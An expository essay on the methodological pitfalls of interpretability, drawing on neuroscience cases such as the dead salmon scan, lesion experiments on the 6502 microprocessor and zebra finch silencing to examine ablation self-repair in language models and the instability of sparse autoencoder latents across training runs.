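*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes the best-known false alarm in neuroscience. The researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond. A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small blocks, called voxels. With a threshold that lets through one false alarm in a thousand, about 130 voxels would pass by chance. According to Science News' *Trawling the brain*, the active regions disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

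The equivalent check in interpretability is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights, where SAEs have also produced latents that looked meaningful. But this check can wrongly cast doubt on a real finding. A random network still turns "excellent" and "terrible" into different lists of numbers, so a probe may be able to separate good film reviews from bad ones. That shows the information was readable without training, but a trained network might still use it.

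### Another level, or a cheaper unit

Songbirds offer an example of a regularity at another level. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports an experiment that permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in an area adult birds need for singing. The song was disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the original, although some of the area's activity remained abnormal. Describing the song's neural basis in terms of the original activity would therefore miss whatever the old and new patterns had in common.

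Researchers can compare what stays the same when a network is retrained or its size is changed. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant while the components that carry it out change. This would favour the algorithm as the unit, provided that it is described specifically enough. "The model finds the right name" is too general, because it is true of every network that succeeds at the task, whatever method the network uses.

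A rival unit may also explain the same data with fewer parts. In motor cortex, rotations in two or three planes captured much of the activity of dozens of neurons, whereas the older account needed a separate tuning curve for each neuron. For networks, one can count how many neurons, latents or attention heads a circuit needs to reproduce a behaviour equally well. But the result depends on how one measures simplicity. An explanation with three attention heads has fewer parts than one with 300 latents, but it may be less informative if each head does a hundred jobs.

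The remaining sign is that removing a unit does not have the predicted effect. This sign looks the most decisive because it comes from an experiment on the system itself, but it is also the hardest to interpret, as a study of a computer chip showed.

### Neuroscience on a processor

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether biologists could fix a radio with their usual methods, such as removing a part from each of a hundred radios and noting how the sound changes. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagined a similar investigation of a computer. One researcher collects computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that all those with a faulty picture have damaged video cards. She learns that the card is necessary for the picture, but not how it produces one.

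Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out this kind of investigation on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. An early Atari games console used an almost identical chip. Another team had already dissolved the casing of real chips, photographed the silicon and traced the connections among the 3,510 transistors to build a simulation accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played the games, so the chip was only starting them up.

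They could check the results because engineers already know how the chip works. A transistor is a switch. A few of them form a logic gate, which computes something like "A and B", and several gates form an adder. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers. A good method would therefore point to registers, adders and the instruction decoder.

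The first experiment imitated a brain lesion. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and recorded whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

No transistor on the chip specialises in a game, but a researcher who treated the chip as a brain might report a set of "Donkey Kong transistors" that are necessary for that game and no other. Suppose one transistor carries a digit from one column to the next when the processor adds two numbers. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games tested that needs this carry before its first frame, disabling the transistor stops only Donkey Kong. If another game that needs the same carry were tested,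 it would also fail, and the transistor would lose its label. The label depends on which games were tested, even though the result is perfectly repeatable.

Some of the 1,565 transistors without an effect may matter only later in a game or in a program that nobody ran. Forcing a transistor on is also different from removing it. A transistor stuck on can send a false signal to other circuits, so a game may fail because of that signal rather than because it lacks the transistor's normal contribution.

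Next, Jonas and Kording looked for tuning, as Hubel and Wiesel had done in cats. They treated each change from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned. Some had a single preferred brightness and others had more complicated curves. But none of the five examples they present is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the chip's computations and the picture on the screen change between stages of the game.

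Moving to the population did not solve the problem. Jonas and Kording used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the activity of all the transistors as a sum of a few patterns, each with a strength that varies over time:

X ≈ WH

X is the table of every transistor's activity at every moment. One of the two smaller tables, W and H, contains the patterns and the other contains their strengths, and neither may contain negative numbers. An SAE's decoder is similar, but it has far more patterns and uses only a few at a time. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, then compared the patterns' strengths over time with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern closely followed the processor's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

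The chip does use these variables, so the method succeeded in one sense. But someone who knew only these patterns would not know that the chip contains an adder or carries out instructions. In a brain or a language model, where nobody knows the answer beforehand, researchers could easily mistake three such matches for the beginning of an explanation. A unit can track something real, and even important, without being the unit that explains the computation.

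Other standard methods gave mixed results. An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into "types" by their connections. Some of these types corresponded to circuits with a particular role, although the chip physically has only one type of transistor. Average activity in different regions showed rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. A method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where results collect, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

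### How good a stand-in is the chip?

The chip differs from a brain in ways that could make these methods look worse than they are. It carries out instructions one after another, so the same adder serves every game, while brains do much more in parallel. Jonas and Kording concede that looking for tuning is arguably more justified in brains because brain areas are more specialised. Neurons also vary in type, behave partly at random and typically have far more inputs than a transistor. Brains also evolved, rather than being designed by a small team over a few years as the 6502 was.

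The choice of behaviours also matters, because starting a video game involves many operations and a careful experimenter would test them one at a time. Jonas and Kording agree that the lesions would have been much more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, for example by making it repeat a single addition. They presented their study as a check on the naive use of common methods, and it is weaker evidence against experiments designed to separate operations. Neuroscientists try to do this too, but it is hard to find a task that engages only one function of a brain.

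In some respects, a language model is more like the chip than a brain is, because researchers can record and change every part of it. But a language model acquired its parts through training, and it often keeps working when one is missing, whereas disabling any one of 1,560 transistors on the chip stopped all three games.

These differences limit what we can conclude from the study about the units of brains and language models. They are a weaker defense of the methods, since Jonas and Kording had complete recordings, no noise and perfect control, and still could not work out the chip's known design from their results. So a clear tuning curve or a specific lesion effect is not enough to establish a unit in a system whose design is unknown.

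### Silencing and lesions in the zebra finch

Another difficulty with living brains is that the rest of the system reacts to the damage. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied this reaction in male zebra finches, which learn a courtship song and repeat it with little variation. An area called HVC, which is thought to generate the song's timing, receives excitatory input from another area, Nif.

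The experimenters injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the Nif of five birds. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were severely degraded and resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults without HVC. The same dose injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no such effect, so leakage into HVC could not explain the result. Nif therefore seems to help produce the song.

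Permanent damage suggested the opposite. When the experimenters destroyed Nif with a toxin, the birds started singing again two days later, and their songs were much the same as before. The birds had not sung in the meantime, so they could not have relearned the song through practice.

To find out what had happened during those two days, the team destroyed Nif on one side of the brain with an electric current while recording from HVC. In four birds they destroyed more than 80 per cent of it. HVC's spontaneous activity immediately dropped sharply, and some of the first songs after the damage were badly degraded. By the second day the song was back to normal, and by the third, HVC's activity during singing differed from the original by no more than the usual drift in such recordings.

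A simple model could explain the recovery. It represented HVC as a chain of neurons, each setting off the next, with extra input from Nif. Without that input, many neurons failed to reach their firing threshold, so activity moved along the chain more slowly and often stopped early. The model's neurons then gradually lowered their thresholds until the chain worked again. The real birds also sang more slowly and broke off more songs after the damage, and both problems faded over the following days. Otchy and colleagues could not exclude other mechanisms.

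They concluded that Nif is permissive for the song, meaning that HVC normally needs Nif's input to function but does not get the song from it. An instructive area would provide information or a computation that the rest of the system lacks. They found a similar discrepancy in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex with muscimol ruined the rats' performance, but in earlier work rats had kept the skill when tested 5 to 10 days after permanent damage to the motor cortex.

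Permanent lesions can also give the wrong answer. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that an animal may recover either because the lost area was never directly involved or because another area took over its job. The recordings from HVC support the first explanation for Nif. The second fits two areas that control quick eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. According to *Methods matter*, permanently losing one of them causes only temporary difficulties, but losing both causes lasting ones. Someone who tested them separately could wrongly conclude that neither was important.

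When one group of neurons is silenced, another can become active almost immediately. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment on neurons in the hippocampus that had been active when animals were in a place they associated with cocaine. When researchers silenced these neurons with light, others that had been quiet became active. The animals then stopped preferring the place, so the new activity did not restore the old behaviour. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised by the difference between temporary and permanent manipulations, since any one of them may give only partial information.

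### Self-repair in language models

A language model's weights don't change while it is running, so it cannot recover over two days as a finch does. In that respect, an ablation is more like an injection of muscimol than a permanent lesion, unless the researcher trains the damaged model further. But later layers receive different input after an ablation and can respond to it immediately.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed such responses in a model with 7 billion parameters that was completing factual statements. They measured the logit of the model's preferred next token (a word or piece of a word), which is the token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to this logit, and later MLP layers, which had been pushing the logit down, pushed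 less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these responses together offset about 70 per cent of the reduction in the logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of the network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them, but this model had been trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda then measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, leaving aside its influence on later parts. Self-repair is the difference between the actual change in the logit and the change in the head's direct effect:

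self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If nothing else in the model responded, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who measured only the 0.2 fall would underestimate the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models. It was usually incomplete, and for the same head it varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Part of the self-repair came from rescaling rather than from another component taking over. A transformer divides its final activation by a measure of the activation's size before computing its logits. Removing a head often makes the activation smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. They estimated that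 this rescaling could make up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, but warned against taking the figure as precise.

Another part came from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, their combined effect is 0.3. When the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The 0.7 difference looks like a repair, but the neuron has only lost the signal it was responding to.

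Rushing and Nanda thought that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of opposition is the explanation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the signal for the verdict. They then varied this signal in steps, with λ = 1 for its normal value, 0 for a neutral value and −1 for the value it would have for the opposite verdict. For most of the later parts they tested, the contribution to the correct verdict followed a straight line:

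contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. A neuron with own = 0.2 and γ = −1 contributes 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 in the intact model, so it works against the verdict. When the signal is neutral, it contributes 0.2. Researchers running an ablation study would measure a gain of 1 and might call the neuron a backup, even though it follows the same rule in both cases.

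Of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and of those, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three strengths of the signal predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 parts because their weights were connected to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, they found a simple rule by studying individual neurons and directions, whereas work on whole attention heads had found mostly noise. Part of the apparent disorder may therefore have come from using too coarse a unit.

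The amount of self-repair also depends on the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed the heads that retrieve the right name in the indirect-object task from six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. They compared the models where the removed heads had been adding 0.5 to the correct name's advantage over the wrong one. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for the whole loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 was still missing from the output.

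Much of the difference came from heads that normally suppress the correct name. They reduced its advantage by about 1.1 in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest had more suppression that could be lifted. This fits Ahmad and colleagues' account, although the task and models were different. Removing a head can therefore have no visible effect in one model and a large effect in another, even if the head contributed equally in both. If the trend continues in models above 12 billion parameters and for other tasks, ablation will understate the importance of heads less in the largest models.

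Ablation can still help find circuits despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will seldom hide them, though it may lead researchers to misclassify borderline ones. A stranger problem is that how easy a head is to interpret may not indicate how much it matters. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews an experiment that removed each of the 48 heads of a small translation model in turn. Some heads with easily described patterns were dispensable, while some with obscure patterns were critical.

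The backup name movers suggest that a single head is too small a unit for some tasks. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the activation that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names. Both groups seem to respond to the same signal that a name needs moving, and the earlier group usually acts on it first. It may be better to explain the behaviour by the job the groups share, and to treat each head as one of several parts that can do it.

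Removing the heads together would test this idea, just as removing both eye-movement areas revealed what removing either one alone had not. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for the disturbance that any ablation causes. It compares removing blocks from a vision model with making changes of the same size that are unrelated to what the blocks computed. How the rest of the model compensated depended on the content of the blocks, not just on the size of the change.

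Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part performs before removing it, and predicting what should change and what should stay the same. On the 6502, if a transistor is really a "Donkey Kong transistor", every other program should run without it, but if it is a "carry transistor", any program that needs that carry should go wrong. A short program that only adds two numbers whose sum needs the carry would be enough to decide between the two labels.

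## Whether learned features recur when training is repeated

To test a label such as "carry transistor", an experimenter has to be able to find the same part again. This is easy on the 6502, where every transistor has a fixed place on the chip. An SAE latent has no fixed place because it is a product of training. Researchers can repeat the training on the same network, changing only the dictionary size or the seed, so any difference between the resulting dictionaries comes from the SAEs. If latents are the network's own parts, most of them should reappear in the new dictionaries.

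### Splitting, composition and absorption

The first problem arose when researchers changed the dictionary's size. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place: one for letters, one for digits and one for stretches that encode readable text. This is called feature splitting, and it would matter little if larger dictionaries only described the same parts in more detail. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries meet a stricter standard. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

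Leask and colleagues tested completeness by stitching. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. Then they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If adding a latent reduces the error, the smaller SAE lacked that information, and the latent is called "novel". If the error grows, the smaller SAE already had the information and now counts it twice, and the latent is called a "reconstruction latent". For example, if the smaller SAE already reconstructs "Korean text" at the correct strength of 3, adding a second latent for Korean text raises the total to 6, so the new latent has to replace the old one.

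Trying every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles, and about 0.7 for directions 45 degrees apart. Latents from the larger SAE were usually novel if their similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. One of these responded to "make sure", and its closest match in the smallest SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. On text that activated this latent, the smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, twice the difference for the SAE that had the latent. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest.

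The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete. The error was still falling at the largest size, so the largest dictionary may have been incomplete too.

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggested that the larger SAE had combined old latents instead of splitting them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, six latents can cover every input, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination its own, so that only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, just as it favoured the latent for "citation with HTTP request" in the earlier example, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

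To test whether large dictionaries contain such combinations, they trained a "meta-SAE" on the latents. They treated the directions of 49,152 latents as activations and rebuilt each one from about four of the meta-SAE's 2,304 dictionary entries. A latent for Albert Einstein was rebuilt from entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The entries also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained on the network's activations.

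This is good evidence that the larger dictionary's latents are not atomic, but weaker evidence about what the network does. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions. The "Einstein" direction may also lie close to the "scientist" direction because the network treats similar subjects similarly, even if it doesn't combine simpler features to represent Einstein. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task.

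Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes it with a general latent for "starts with the letter L" and a specific one for "lion". The specific latent may keep the general one from being active on "lion", although both should apply. The loss function favors this because it penalizes activity. Suppose the network represents "starts with L" along (1, 0) and "lion" along (0, 1), so that the word "lion" produces the activation (1, 1). Rebuilding this activation from one latent for each property takes 1 + 1 = 2 units of activity. If the "lion" latent points along (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild the activation alone with 1.41 units, leaving the "starts with L" latent inactive on "lion". The "starts with L" latent still responds to "lamp" and "ladder", so its label looks right on the examples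 a researcher is likely to check. Anyone who used it to detect words beginning with L would miss an arbitrary set of them.

### The same data with another seed

Paulo and Belrose kept the dictionary's size fixed and changed only the seed. Most of their SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep the k most active latents for each input and set the rest to zero. Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions, which determine when a latent is active, and once on the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

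Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia layer with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict with 87 per cent accuracy when the latent was active. The cosine similarity between this latent and its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

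Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a more encouraging result from a larger experiment. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. On average, about 75 per cent did. About half of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and roughly a tenth were unstable, reappearing in 5 per cent or fewer.

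The 30 and 75 per cent figures measure nearly the same thing, since an average reappearance rate of 0.75 means that about 75 per cent of latents have a match in a typical second SAE. But they come from different networks and dictionaries, and from different tests for a match. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, so two latents could match even if they were active on different inputs. In one of the experiments on images of handwritten digits in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026), 48 per cent of latents had a match by decoder direction alone, but under 2 per cent passed the stricter test of Paulo and Belrose. The gap may be smaller in language models. Both Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found that requiring one-to-one matches made little difference.

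Training details can change the result just as much. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs for each of several values of k, the number of active latents. With k = 64, 64 per cent of the latents had a match in both of the other SAEs, but with k = 256 only 3 per cent did. Most latents in the k = 256 SAEs were never active, yet even among the active ones only about 16 per cent recurred.

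| Study | Network | Latents | Directions compared | Latents that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% in a second SAE |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% in a second SAE |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder | 75% in a typical second SAE |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 64 | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Decoder | 64% in both of two others |
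| Lim and colleagues, k = 256 | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Decoder | 3% in both of two others |

Jedryszek and Crook also studied the third layer of Pythia-70M, and fewer than 10 per cent of the latents in their standard SAEs had a match by decoder direction. Their dictionaries were twice as large as those of Lim and colleagues, and the training differed. Training length alone can have a large effect. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, 15 per cent were stable after 50 million tokens and 76 per cent after a billion. All these percentages may be somewhat too high. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every SAE the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues suspect makes the dictionaries easier to match.

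Latents may also fail to recur because each SAE captures only a sample of the features present, as Golgi's stain did with neurons. If so, larger dictionaries should cover more of the real features and overlap more with each other. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite on Pythia-160M, where overlap fell as dictionaries grew. Gerasimov and colleagues found both patterns when they increased dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. The share of unstable latents fell from 22 to 9 per cent in an early layer of GPT-2, but rose from 6 to 47 per cent in a middle layer of Pythia-160M. Sampling could still explain the rise if larger dictionaries introduce finer distinctions faster than they can cover them, but then the list of features would have no natural end and no dictionary could be complete.

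### When latents change but their subspace does not

A latent without a match may still belong to a region of activation space that both SAEs describe. Suppose that one SAE has three latents along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and that an SAE trained from another seed has these three:

- (2, 2, −1)/3
- (−1, 2, 2)/3
- (2, −1, 2)/3

Each has length one and is at right angles to the others. The cosine between one of them and an axis is its coordinate on that axis, so the highest is 2/3, or 0.67. A researcher who required a cosine of at least 0.7 for a match would count every latent as lost. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space. The activation (1, 1, 1), for example, is the sum of all three latents in either dictionary.

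Which dictionary is better depends on the data. The first can represent the activation (3, 0, 0) with one latent, while the second needs all three, at strengths 2, −1 and 2, and an ordinary SAE cannot produce the negative strength. If most activations lay along the axes, training would favour the axes. We should therefore expect seeds to disagree where the data only weakly favour one set of directions, or where training settles on a solution that small adjustments cannot improve, even though a better one exists. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to such local solutions, which are common with this kind of loss function. A concept laid out along a curve could also cause disagreement, since many sets of straight directions approximate a curve about equally well.

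Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that unstable latents are arbitrary choices within a shared space. The main directions along which one SAE's unstable latents vary captured the unstable latents of other SAEs almost as well as its own. The unstable latents also spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones, roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 compared with about 620. But a shared space of that size constrains the latents much less than the three-dimensional space in the example.

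They also trained SAEs on artificial data built from 100 known features in a space of 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs did recover the plane itself much better than chance. Latents can therefore fail to recur even when the underlying features are real. When this happens in a language model, the network may have no preferred directions in that region, or it may have directions that the SAE cannot find, and repeating the training does not show which is the case.

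Lim and colleagues examined the opposite worry, that some matches are accidental. In a crowded region, a latent could pass the 0.7 threshold because an unrelated latent happens to lie nearby. They measured crowding as a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents recurred more often than isolated ones, although they had expected the reverse because each seed would be forced to find the isolated ones. The matches were not accidental, since the activity of a stable latent and its match typically had a correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while the correlation with the next-closest latent was at most 0.03. Stable latents therefore recur individually, and only the unstable ones need to be explained in terms of subspaces.

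Two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still decompose the same input differently. Suppose that both have latents along (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and that each may use two at a time. The activation (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first latent plus 1.4 times the second, but it is also the sum of the other two. One SAE could use the first pair and the other the second, and both would rebuild the activation perfectly.

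*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that this can happen with a fixed dictionary, and also measures agreement between TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. When the latents of two SAEs were paired, their average cosine similarity was fairly high, at 0.81. But only about 40 per cent of the latents active in at least one of the SAEs for a given input were active in both. This matters most to someone using latents to explain a particular output, because the latents in the explanation could differ depending on the seed.

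### Random networks

Recurrence is useful partly because a feature can have an accurate label even if the network did not learn it in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. A language model labelled 100 latents per SAE, then used each label to judge whether highlighted words in new examples activated the latent. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, though the trained networks scored noticeably better in the smallest models. The labels were nearly useless only in a control where the same word produced a different random input each time it occurred.

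A likely reason is that text is already sparse, since any given word is absent most of the time. Even a random network keeps different words distinct, so an SAE can find a latent for one. Latents from the random networks did mostly respond to one or a few tokens, at every depth. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, so Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing of interest there. Their result does show that a high average label score is not evidence of learned features.

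Gerasimov and colleagues ran the same kind of control on GPT-2 and named it after the dead salmon. Labels for latents from the random network could again score well, but the share of stable latents collapsed. So the high recurrence in the trained GPT-2 depends on something the network learned, not just on its architecture and the text.

### Known features and unreliable benchmarks

Researchers can also test whether SAEs find the right directions by using artificial data in which those directions are known. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used artificial activations that were each a sum of a few of 16,384 known directions, as SAEs assume. Some features occur only when a broader "parent" feature does. For example, "lion" occurs only with "starts with L". Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types, with 4,096 latents each, and matched their latents to the known directions.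 The average cosine of the matches ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Even the highest average corresponds to an angle of about 38 degrees between a latent and its matched direction.

Heap and colleagues had recovered known features almost perfectly from simpler artificial data, provided the dictionary was large enough and the sparsity penalty was in the right range. SAEs can therefore work as intended, but they can also miss the right directions even when the data do consist of directions. Missing or distorted latents in a language model are not enough to show that directions are the wrong unit, because the SAE may be at fault.

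To improve SAEs, researchers need to know which ones are better. They usually compare them on a set of tests called SAEBench. Chanin checked six of its measures, and two failed badly. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for instance between being a doctor and being male. The test removes the latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The other, targeted probe perturbation, removes latents tied to one profession and checks that only the classifier for that profession suffers. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. Spurious correlation removal, at its standard setting, also ranked a perfect artificial dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

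The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing, in which a simple classifier detects a property from a few latents. But an SAE can score well on probing without having learned the right directions. On the artificial data, classifiers given 16 latents detected single features with over 99 per cent accuracy for almost every SAE, including those whose average match with the true directions was far from perfect. Chanin also cites Korznikov and colleagues, who found that dictionaries with random features matched trained SAEs on labelling, probing and causal editing.

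Small improvements are especially hard to detect. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each and computed 34 scores. Only seven of the scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the other 27, which variant scored best depended on the seed. If researchers hope to refine the latent through a series of small improvements to SAEs, many of their comparisons may reflect noise.

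### More consistent dictionaries

Defenders of the latent can reply that unstable latents, those that fail to recur, are mostly unimportant. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by removing latents from the SAE's reconstruction and feeding the result back into GPT-2. Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Even then, removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones.

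Unstable latents also typically responded to fragments of spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while stable ones responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from their labels alone with 88 per cent accuracy.

This is a good reason to trust stable latents more than the overall percentages would suggest. It is a weaker reason to ignore the rest, because rare events barely affect average prediction loss. A latent active on one token in a million can hardly change the average, whatever it does on that token, but that token may be the one that matters for safety work.

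Researchers can also make dictionaries more consistent, most simply by going back to the older SAEs that penalise activity. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3 per cent of the latents in such an SAE were unstable and 81 per cent were stable. But it explained less of the variance in the activations, 83 per cent compared with 89 per cent for a TopK SAE with about the same number of active latents. Training TopK SAEs for longer helped up to a point, but about 8 per cent of their latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

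Pooling largely avoids this drawback. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the new dictionary. This dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents, although some latents became less reproducible during that training.

On SAEBench, the pooled dictionary's probing score was 0.673, against 0.656 for an ordinary SAE. Chanin estimated, using another SAE, that differences below about 0.035 on this test are unreliable, so this difference probably means little. The label score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, which is more than Chanin's threshold for that measure. The pooled dictionary scored slightly lower on the two tests that Chanin advises against using.

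Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights when they trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. By the strict test, the proportion of shared latents rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent of those still in use. But the penalty also left about 90 per cent of the latents unused, and one SAE had only 1,699 of its 16,384 still in use. By these figures, the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Much of the percentage increase therefore came from the smaller total. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar ones, but they did not test this.

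Nelson and colleagues tried to make latents in different SAEs active on the same inputs. Allowing latents to have negative strengths raised the overlap between the active latents of two SAEs on Pythia-160M from 40 to 63 per cent, but slightly increased reconstruction error. Adding a more powerful encoder and a penalty on overlapping directions gave almost perfect agreement on artificial data, but an overlap of only 38 per cent on Pythia-160M, no better than the ordinary TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues blame the training procedure, because this version had the lowest reconstruction error.

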